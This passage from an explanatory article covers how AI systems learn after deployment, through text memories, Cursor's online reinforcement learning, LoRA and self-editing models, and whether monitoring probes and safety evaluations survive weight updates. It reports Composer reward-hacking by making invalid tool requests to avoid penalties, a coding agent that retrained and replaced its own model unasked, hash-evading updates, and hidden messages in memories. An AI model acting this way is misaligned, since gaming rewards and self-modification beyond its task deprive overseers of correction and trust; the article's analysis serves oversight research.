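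One remedy is to start from an empty memory and add one note at a time, which takes another 21 runs. This finds notes that are enough on their own but misses those that work only in combination. Testing random selections of notes is better, as the Mythos 5 investigators did with their edits. Suppose any one of three notes causes a refund, and each note has a 50 percent chance of being included in each of 200 runs. Runs with a given one of the three always end in a refund. Runs without it do so 75 percent of the time, because that is how often at least one of the other two is present. This 25-point difference is easy to detect with about 100 runs of each kind. If the refund requires two particular notes together, runs with a given one of them end in a refund half the time, and runs without it never do.

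If the scaffold always retrieves the five best-matching notes, deleting one brings the sixth into the context, so the test changes two things at once. An investigator can avoid this by fixing the list of retrieved notes and replacing the deleted one with neutral text of similar length.

Deleting a note may also not remove its effects, because the agent may have used it to write other notes. In the severance example, deleting both emails would leave the summary in place. To remove their influence completely, an investigator would need either to have a record of which notes came from which or to rebuild the memory from the original sessions without those emails.

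### The case for text, and its limits

Some AI safety researchers want agents to store what they learn during use as natural-language text. Caleb Biddulph, for example, argues for agents like Claude Code, which write their memories as text in visible steps and reason in words when they use those memories. People can then inspect what an agent has learned and undo it. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* also says that readable memories are easier to audit, but warns that they may be less competitive and that a model could still hide messages in them.

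Others doubt that text will be enough for the hardest tasks. Models are poor at handling many related ideas in their context at once, and an expert's skill may be difficult to put into notes. If a model were trained only on texts written before 1930, a large file of notes on modern physics would help it answer questions, but probably wouldn't make it as good a researcher as training on modern physics would. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has argued that open-ended learning is impossible without changing the weights.

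Current text memories have serious weaknesses, but these reflect the limits of today's memory systems more than the limits of text. *Always-On Agents* cites a test in which agents kept their memories consistent with a changing world well under 40 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that even with the full history in context, models struggled with questions that required combining all of it, such as how often a value had changed. But they suggest that agents could keep track of such answers as they write their notes. Better models also write better notes. In a memory that the model managed itself, outdated answers fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o mini to 6 percent with the newer GPT-6 Luna.

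Several of Redwood Research's proposed safeguards would also work with memories nobody can read. A developer can regularly reset an agent's memory, give different copies separate memories, or have a copy with no memory monitor the others. These safeguards are easiest to apply when the memory is a separate file that the scaffold can leave out, such as a Cartridge. There may be no such file when an agent's experience changes its weights.

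## How weights are updated after release

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. Developers do a lot of it before release, and some continue afterwards, training on records of how people use the product. Whatever the model learns is spread across its weights rather than stored in a file of notes that an investigator could read or delete.

### From users' reactions to new weights

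The best-documented examples come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and trains two models for it. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, and Composer is an agent that handles larger coding jobs.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turns users' reactions into a training signal. In a simplified version, a suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

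0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance receives an average reward of 0.15, so it is worth showing. If the chance is only 10 percent, the average reward is −0.15, and the model does better by showing nothing. Training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

This method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

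Cursor later applied a similar process to Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Convert users' responses into rewards.
3. Calculate new values for all the model's weights.
4. Run the new checkpoint on a set of tests to make sure it hasn't become worse.
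5. If it passes, replace the running model.

In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

The process can also teach a model bad habits. Cursor originally threw away examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

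### Low-rank updates

Developers don't have to change every weight. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original weight matrix W and train two much smaller matrices, B and A. The layer then uses:

W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The developer chooses r, which is called the rank. Training W itself changes m × n numbers, while LoRA trains only r × (m + n).

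For example, a matrix with 8,192 rows and 2,048 columns contains 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 32, B and A together contain 32 × (8,192 + 2,048) = 327,680 numbers, about 2 percent as many. With a rank of 256, they contain 2,621,440, or about 16 percent. A higher rank allows more complicated changes, but even a low-rank BA can alter every entry of W.

Developers can store B and A separately, so one base model can have many variants. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. A snapshot of such a variant must include both the base weights and the added matrices. If the developer adds BA to W and keeps only the sum, nobody can recover the original weights without another copy of W or BA.

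### What developers do in practice

Most developers release a new version every few months, usually with a new name, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5 in May 2026. A developer can also update a model on a schedule between named versions, as Cursor has done with Tab and Composer. In both cases the weights stay fixed while the model is answering a user.

A model that learned during use would instead change its lasting weights as it worked, so a user who corrected a mistake in the morning might be talking to a different model by the afternoon. The temporary fast weights described earlier don't count as this kind of learning, because the software resets them. Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that, as of December 2025, no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. S&P Global (2026) reported in February 2026 that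 most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights during inference.

The closest case since then is Grok 4.20, a general model that Elon Musk's company xAI launched as a public beta in February 2026. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* says the model improves every week based on real-world use, and AIgazine describes a weekly cycle of deployment, data collection, learning and testing. Basenor sells Tesla accessories, and neither outlet is a strong source on xAI's methods. Weekly improvements could come from new weights, new instructions or changes to the surrounding software. Even if xAI changes the weights every week, these are scheduled updates like Cursor's, only less frequent.

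Other recent products use notes instead. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex, its coding tool, that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when its context fills up.

Learning from each user is difficult partly because all the requests in a server's batch share the same weights. Giving everyone a full personal copy would take a lot of memory, though small LoRA matrices would take much less. If the model instead learned from everyone through one shared set of weights, a few malicious users could teach it something harmful for everyone. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists such poisoning among the problems that developers need to solve before they let deployed models change routinely, along with privacy, testing, reverting to an earlier version, and forgetting, which researchers have studied for decades.

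### Why new learning erases old learning

When a network trains only on new material, it often loses abilities it had before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because many tasks use the same weights, and training on one task changes those weights without preserving performance on the others.

Training a model on a new task can change its output on an old one. For example, a model might output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at 1. It correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1) from an old task. A new task requires the input (1, 0) to give 3. Gradient descent on the new task raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The old input now gives 4 instead of 2.

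The model could have given both correct answers, since weights of 3 and −1 give 2 on the old task and 3 on the new one. Training on both examples together would have found those weights. Developers therefore often mix old material into the new training data, which they call replay or rehearsal. This takes more computation as the amount of old material grows.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to avoid the problem by changing very few numbers at a time. They replaced one block in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, each holding 1,024 trainable numbers. Each token reads only a few slots. For every batch of new text, they scored each slot:

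score = (slot's share of reads in this batch) × log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n is how many of those batches used the slot. The researchers set N to 1,000. Suppose two slots each account for 1 percent of the reads in a new batch. If all 1,000 ordinary batches used the first slot, its score is 0.01 × log(1) = 0. If only nine used the second slot, its score is 0.01 × log(1001/10) ≈ 0.046. The second slot is the better place to store the new fact, because changing it should disturb less of what the model already knows.

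They then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, updating the 500 highest-scoring slots each time, and measured how well it still answered questions from a different set. Its score on those questions fell by 11 percent. The scores of comparable models fell by 71 percent with LoRA and by 89 percent when training changed all the weights. Part of the advantage came from a different training algorithm, but sparse updates caused less forgetting even when all the models used the same one.

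The fly's mushroom body limits interference in a similar way, because different smells activate mostly different Kenyon cells.

Later tests of sparse updates had weaker results. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and trained it on medical exam questions. Its score rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of its earlier abilities changed by no more than about a point. The model forgot less than it did with LoRA or full fine-tuning, but it also learned less.

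Limiting each update doesn't guarantee that a model will retain what it learned earlier. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) describes experiments that restricted every training step to protect earlier learning. All 8,192 updates stayed within the tolerance, yet the Mistral model retained only about 4 percent of the answers it had learned before.

### No single update rule works everywhere

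A method that prevents forgetting may be wrong for a task that requires replacing learned information. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Some changed the weights, while others changed the prompt or compressed the context.

Two of the weight-changing methods produced opposite patterns. Self-distillation fine-tuning trains a model on new material while keeping its predictions close to those of the previous version. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model generate several answers to each question and reinforces the ones that earn the most reward.

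When the model was trained on tool use, then finance, then biology, self-distillation was the only one of the eight methods that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It also did well at predicting from company reports whether a share price would rise, a much noisier task. After training on successive years up to 2020, its accuracy on future years reached about 62 percent. GRPO got worse at this task, probably because random price movements rewarded the wrong answers.

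The results reversed when the researchers used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GRPO improved on the changed facts without getting worse on the unchanged ones. Self-distillation had trouble learning the changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

Forgetting also occurred without any change to the weights. One method that rewrites the model's prompt improved finance scores by almost 40 percent, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the prompt for biology. The study tested only one fairly small model, with its reasoning mode turned off, and larger models may behave differently.

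These results help explain why Cursor could update its models so often. Its products have a narrow purpose and receive rapid feedback from many users. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the company cares only about software engineering inside Cursor. It would matter little to Cursor if Composer became worse at writing poetry, though the same decline would be a loss for a general chatbot.

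### A model that edits its own weights

In all these methods, a training algorithm decides how each weight should change. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let the model choose the changes instead. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to a copy of its own weights and to its graded answers to practice maths problems. It could write code to inspect and change the copy, and run the copy up to 20 times to test its edits. The software blocked gradient descent. The weights of the model doing the editing stayed the same throughout each session.

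In one session, the model noticed that many of its answers never finished. It compared its activations on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and found the direction u that separated the two groups in layer 8. It then weakened that direction by 5 percent in the layer's two output matrices:

W ← W − 0.05·u·uᵀW

This is a rank-one update, the smallest kind that LoRA can make. It raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

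The largest gain came from a second series of eight sessions, in which the software also tested each proposed edit on reserved problems. The model withdrew its edits in five sessions and submitted them in three. The best submission raised accuracy on the same 490 problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8 percent. It added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer, a setting that helps control how quickly the layer's temporary memory fades.

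After this edit, fewer answers hit the 16,384-token limit. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated one sentence 549 times without answering. The edit therefore probably did more to help the model finish its work than to improve its understanding of maths. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show a model building on its own earlier edits.

Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the model by filling eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5 percent to zero. The model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values. This change alone restored accuracy to 55 percent, but the full repair, which also altered 19 healthy matrices, restored it to only 33 percent. The new values in the damaged rows were uncorrelated with the originals, so two copies can perform almost equally well on a test with some very different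 weights.

Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion model withdrew its edits after they ruined its answers, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

This kind of edit is easier to investigate than ordinary training because it consists of a short program, often with the model's stated reason for the change, though that reason may be wrong. Gradient descent leaves millions or billions of small adjustments with no explanation.

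### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

People often confirm which model they have by computing a hash of its file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a kind of update that this check doesn't detect.

The method uses the gaps between the values that a low-precision file can store. To save space, developers often round each weight to one of 16 values, so that each weight takes 4 bits. The numbers that round to the same value form a cell. Suppose the possible values are 0.1 apart and a weight is stored as 0.3. Its cell runs from 0.25 to 0.35, so the running model can use 0.33 instead, and rounding that number would still give the released value.

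Training keeps each weight inside its cell with a bounded version of LoRA:

running weight = stored weight + M·tanh(s·c)

Here c is the matching entry of a low-rank matrix, s is a fixed scale, and M is the largest safe change. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the weight can't leave its cell no matter how long training continues. In the example, M could be slightly less than 0.05.

The developer stores these changes in a separate file. With this method, published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma learned 83 to 99 percent of a set of real facts. Rounding the running weights again gave the released value for every weight the method was meant to constrain.

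The running model nevertheless differs from the released one, and Liu and colleagues say that earlier test results do not carry over to it. In one series of six updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, fell by 8.2 points after the first update. The released file was still unchanged then, so its hash would not have revealed the difference. Rounding the running model's weights would also have produced an exact match with the file.

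Anyone who checks a model by its file therefore needs to find out what else the software loads. A complete check would cover the released file, the update file and the code that combines them, or compare the running weights at full precision. Keeping the update in a separate file also helps investigators, because removing the update restores the released model exactly.

The cells can hold only a limited amount. In a series of six updates to an 8-billion-parameter model, mixing old material into the training kept every earlier task at no less than 92.8 percent of its original score, but the score on newly taught material fell from 0.761 for the first task to 0.376 for the last. After every second task, the researchers made more room by rounding the weights to new stored values, which produced a new file with a new hash.

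### How updates differ from changes in synapses

Synapses change continuously, while a model's weights change only when it is updated. In the four days it took the mice in Pfeiffer's study to lose about 40 percent of their original spines, Composer could go through 19 updates. These figures don't show which system changed more, because an update may move each weight only slightly. But an investigator has five hours between updates when every weight stays the same, while synapses can change during a measurement.

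Synapses and stored weights also change for different reasons. Dvorkin and Ziv estimated that about half of the change in a synapse's size is spontaneous, but stored weights stay the same until someone, or software given the means, runs an update. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to. A synapse responds to activity in its own brain, whereas an update to a shared model can pool the reactions of many people and change what all of them receive.

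Developers can also keep every earlier version. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, a checkpoint takes up about 2.1 terabytes. Saving one every five hours for a year would produce 1,752 checkpoints totaling about 3,600 terabytes, which is large but feasible for a company that trains such models. If each update contained 2 percent as many numbers as the full model, a year of updates would take up about 73 terabytes.

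An investigator with two checkpoints can subtract one from the other to find the exact change in every weight. Electron microscopy can't provide this for a brain because the first scan destroys the tissue. To find out why the weights changed, the investigator also needs the users' data, the rewards and the training settings, which the developer may not have kept.

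## Whether findings survive a change in the weights

Subtracting one checkpoint from another shows exactly which weights an update changed, but not whether a finding about the old version still holds. A probe, a circuit or a safety test result may describe the new version just as well, or not at all.

### A circuit that changed within one epoch

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, followed a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, as it learned new facts. They trained it with LoRA on up-to-date versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages for ten epochs, or passes through the material.

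Before training and after each epoch, they looked for the circuit the model used to name a country's head of state. Their method treats the model's attention heads and MLP blocks as points joined by edges. It estimates how much the answer would change if each edge carried its value from a different prompt, and keeps the 50,000 edges with the largest effects. They then compared each circuit with the original:

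similarity = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

If training replaced half of the 50,000 edges, the two circuits would share 25,000 of 75,000 distinct edges, a similarity of 0.33. Mousavi and colleagues report that most of the original edges were gone after the first epoch and that the overlap kept falling.

The new facts didn't last either. In a longer run on 100 pages, the model's factual accuracy peaked at about 37 to 38 percent after three to five epochs, then fell to between 20 and 23 percent, although it was still training on the same pages.

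The circuit may have changed less than it seems. An edge that drops from 49,990th place to 50,010th counts as replaced, even if its effect has hardly changed. Mousavi and colleagues also tested how well the original set of edges could produce the right answer at each stage of training. Those edges did best in the last epochs, long after the method had stopped selecting most of them. Li and Subramani's comparison of methods also showed that two searches can find very different circuits even when the weights are identical.

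### Different parts, same algorithm

Older work on circuits found more stability. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits through the original training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model had 154 checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens.

In one task, John and Mary go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Some attention heads copy the correct name to the output, while others make the repeated name less likely. Individual heads started or stopped performing these functions during training, but the models kept using the same overall algorithm. The number of components in a circuit also varied considerably.

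The two studies' results probably differ partly because a list of edges goes out of date when one head takes over another's function, while a description of the functions stays accurate. The tasks also differ. Working out who received the drink is a general language skill that ordinary text keeps exercising, whereas Mousavi and colleagues were training the model on the same kind of knowledge whose circuit they measured. Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether the algorithm would survive it.

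### Which features an update damages

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer an explanation for why training damages some of a model's knowledge and leaves the rest alone. They treat each feature as a direction φ in the activations, which later parts of the network read by multiplying it by another vector. When a new task reads the feature with a vector w, one step of gradient descent changes φ as follows:

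φ ← φ − h·e·f·w

Here h is the step size, e is the error on the new task (the model's output minus the correct one), and f is how active the feature is.

Suppose φ = (1, 0), and an old task reads it with the vector (1, 0), getting 1. The new task reads the same feature with w = (1, 1) and also gets 1, but the correct output is −1, so the error is 2. If f = 1 and h = 0.25, and w stays fixed for simplicity, then:

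- φ changes by −0.25 × 2 × 1 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, −0.5), and becomes (0.5, −0.5).
- The old task now reads 0.5 instead of 1.
- If the new task had not used the feature, f would have been 0 and φ would not have changed.

Training on a new task therefore damages features least when the task doesn't activate them or uses them in the same way as before, and most when it activates them but has to use them differently. This is only approximately true of real networks. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks weights at every step and can weaken features that the new task doesn't use. Forgetting was also worse in deeper networks.

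In the example, the old task could recover its signal by reading the feature with (1, −1) instead, which gives 1 again. To test this in a real network, Masip and colleagues trained an image model on five pairs of categories, one pair after another. They then rebuilt its classifiers for the earlier pairs to read the features in their new directions. This restored accuracy for the first pair but helped the others only slightly, probably because their features had weakened as well as changed direction.

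### Probes and dictionaries after fine-tuning

Investigators need to know whether tools made for one version of a model work on the next. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on base models, which have only learned to predict text, and then used them on chat models made from those base models. The autoencoders worked well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, except on unusually large activations, which were fewer than 1 percent of the total. They failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed far more than usual between the base and chat versions.

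Adapting an autoencoder also took much less training than starting again. For Mistral 7B, adapting one with a further 5 million tokens worked about as well as training a new one on 800 million.

Probes can also keep working after a model's weights change. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original type of test and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a different set of prompts.

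A 30-degree rotation should leave about 87 percent of the separation between the two groups, because cos 30° ≈ 0.87. The probes often kept more than the angle predicted, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions the probes don't use. The angle was a poor predictor of which probes would lose accuracy, so testing the probe itself is better.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found many more failures. Duan tested probes for four properties at six layers of two models after 12 kinds of update, in 2,520 comparisons. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

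| Update | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to save memory (three types) | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, with the added matrices kept separate | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, with the added matrices merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a model already rounded to 4 bits | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's probes failed more often than Tsatsos's, even though Duan's LoRA updates were a smaller intervention than fine-tuning on 800,000 examples. The size of the update therefore can't easily explain the difference. What the probe detects seems to matter more. Duan's probes for private information had large drops in 57 percent of comparisons, while those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording had them in only 8 percent. The latter used XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos trained on. Tsatsos also chose the layers where the two groups of prompts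 were easiest to separate, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers.

Most of Duan's stale probes could be repaired, which suggests that the information had moved rather than disappeared. In a sample of cases, retraining a probe on the new activations recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. Another repair needs no labels. The investigator runs the same prompts through both versions, finds a matrix that converts the new activations into the old ones, and gives the converted activations to the old probe. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, a fairly generous standard, and this method met it in all 111 cases that needed repair.

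### How the measure changes the answer

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and compared its activations before and after. For a logical reasoning task, the table shows the cosine similarity of the raw activations, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and of the features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from them.

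| Layer (of 26) | Raw activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Both columns describe the same update, but the change looks small in one and large in the other, and either can mislead. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine similarity is 0.98, yet a probe that reads the second number would give the opposite answer. An autoencoder, by contrast, can exaggerate small changes because it sets any feature below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 1, a feature that drops from 1.1 to 0.9 disappears.

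An update can make a probe's threshold unreliable without changing its AUROC. Suppose a harmless request scores −2, a harmful one scores 1, and the software blocks anything above 0. If an update adds 3 to every score, the harmful request still scores higher, so the AUROC is unchanged, but the software now blocks both. Something like this may have happened in Tsatsos's tests. The original probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of requests that sounded harmful but weren't. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent, although their AUROC on these prompts had barely changed. An investigator who reuses a probe therefore has to recheck its threshold as well as its ability to rank requests.

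### Comparing two checkpoints

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the term "model diffing" for the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. A typical comparison has four steps:

1. Keep both versions, with the software and settings needed to run them.
2. Run the same text through both and record the activations. If each version wrote its own text, differences in the text would be mixed up with differences in the weights.
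3. Locate what differs, by subtracting the activations or by describing both sets with one shared dictionary of features.
4. Test whether the difference matters, by adding it to the old version to see if the new behaviour appears, or removing it from the new version to see if the behaviour stops.

Two autoencoders trained separately number their features differently and may not find the same ones. A crosscoder solves this by learning a single dictionary for both versions of the model, though it can make a feature look new when the old version already had it.

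Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO and kept 13 checkpoints. They then trained one autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints and measured how much each feature's average activity changed. Most of the change was in about ten features in the late layers. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step. Some of those that weakened were related to the content of the problems.

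To test whether these features caused the improvement, Du and colleagues added the strengthened ones to the base model's activations.

| Measure | Base model | Base model with features added | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Required format used | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The share of correct answers regardless of format changed much less, so the training had mainly taught the model to format its answers so the grader could parse them. But this conclusion applied only to the early checkpoints. After training continued for 2,000 steps, correct answers in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which suggests the model's reasoning had improved too.

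Other studies also find that fine-tuning changes relatively few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical reasoning. It then removed features instead of adding them, setting the most changed ones to zero and measuring the model's accuracy in maths. The results linked a small group of features to the ability the training had targeted.

When fine-tuning has a narrow purpose, subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's may be enough to reveal it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this difference contains information about the training material, even when both versions process unrelated text. Adding the difference to a model's activations can make it write text that resembles the training examples. The traces are much weaker if the developer mixes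 ordinary text into the training data, so other updates may be harder to read this way.

### Keeping up with frequent updates

A careful comparison takes time, and the model may change again before it is finished. With an update every five hours, as at Cursor, an analysis that takes three days describes a model about 14 versions old by the time it is ready:

72 hours / 5 hours = 14.4

Adding staff wouldn't remove the delay. If 15 teams each started on a different version, they could cover every version, but each result would still arrive three days late.

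An old finding may still hold after an update, though. An investigator can study one reference version in depth, then use quick tests to check the main findings on later versions. For example, if removing a certain direction stops the reference version from refusing harmful requests, the investigator can repeat that test on a few hundred prompts after every update. The prompts should stay the same each time, since a probe's output can also change within a single conversation.

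The table gives rough estimates of what a developer with a five-hour cycle could manage.

| Check | Work for each version | Every update? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure average activations on neutral prompts | About a hundred prompts | Yes |
| Test an existing probe and its threshold | A few hundred labelled prompts | Yes |
| Realign a probe | The same prompts through both versions | Yes |
| Remove a known feature and see if behaviour changes | A few hundred answers with it and without it | Yes |
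| Adapt a sparse autoencoder | Millions of tokens | Possibly |
| Interpret a circuit by hand | About a day, or five versions | No |
| Run broad safety tests with human experts | Thousands of scenarios and many hours of work | No |

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) is an example of the kind that takes the least computation. At each checkpoint, it averages the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and measures how far the average has moved along seven directions associated with traits. It uses these shifts to predict emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

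If there isn't time to test every probe, an investigator can start with those most likely to fail. Duan trained a program to predict which probes would fail from information available before the update, such as the type of update and how well the probe worked originally. With rechecks limited to 30 percent of the probes, the program's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did.

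Researchers should compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with the version before it. If every update rotated a direction by 1 degree the same way, the direction would have rotated 30 degrees after 30 updates, or just over six days, but comparing neighbouring versions would never show more than 1 degree.

False alarms also add up. If a developer runs 50 checks after every update, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent. With 1,752 updates a year, someone would have to investigate false alarms after almost 700 of them.

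### When safety evaluations expire

Safety testers usually examine a model before its release and assume that users will get the same one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this assumption fails if a model learns in use. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from whether users are satisfied, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change its rules. The original test results would still be accurate for the model that was tested, but not for the one in use.

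Repeating the full evaluation after every update would be expensive. It could also change the model if the model learns from the tests. A developer can prevent this by testing a separate copy and keeping the results out of the training data. But a developer that only releases versions that pass the same tests may still select models that do well on those tests and badly elsewhere.

Models with long-term memories are even harder to test. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that testers can't easily recreate months of connected experiences before a model's release. Testing copies at regular intervals during use would avoid this problem, but would take a lot of resources.

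The Oxford article proposes checking whether known safety mechanisms persist, in addition to testing behaviour. If researchers had identified 50 features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after each batch of updates and might notice damage before the model's answers changed. According to the article, the tools for this don't exist yet, because current methods mostly describe models that stay the same.

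The studies of circuits and probes suggest two other ways the check could mislead. Different attention heads could take over the job of refusing, as happened with other jobs in the models Tigges and colleagues studied, and the mechanism would then look damaged even though it still worked. Or the model could learn a way around the original features while they remained intact. Checks on mechanisms therefore can't replace tests of the model's behavior.

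Some behavioural tests may be easy enough to repeat often. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, suggests activation probes and metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model behaves consistently when an irrelevant detail changes. For instance, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night. This test still works after the laws change, because it doesn't depend on a fixed list of correct answers. Chan notes that researchers have not yet applied these methods to models that learn continually, and that the methods probably wouldn't be enough by themselves.

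The Oxford article also proposes requiring a new evaluation once a model has drifted too far from the version that testers approved. Regulators would need to choose carefully how to measure drift. If the minimum similarity were 0.9, Chopra's fine-tuned model would pass when compared by raw activations but fail when compared by autoencoder features.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

Many AI rules treat a model as a finished product. Wilf-Townsend notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use how much computing power went into training to decide which models some of their rules cover. That figure becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities if the model keeps learning after release. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose a developer trains a model not to discriminate, another company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually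 makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change, but the two companies are better able to detect and prevent it.

Regulators of some products already deal with this by asking makers to plan changes in advance. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can give the Food and Drug Administration a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they might bring. If the agency approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again each time.

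The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn. If the provider specified a change in advance and documented it for the original assessment, the change does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. Providers must also limit the risk that a system's biased outputs will feed back into its own learning.

Planning of this kind suits a system with a narrow purpose, such as software that detects tumours in scans and learns from new images. The maker can specify the accuracy each version must reach. It is much harder to list in advance everything a general chatbot might learn from millions of users.
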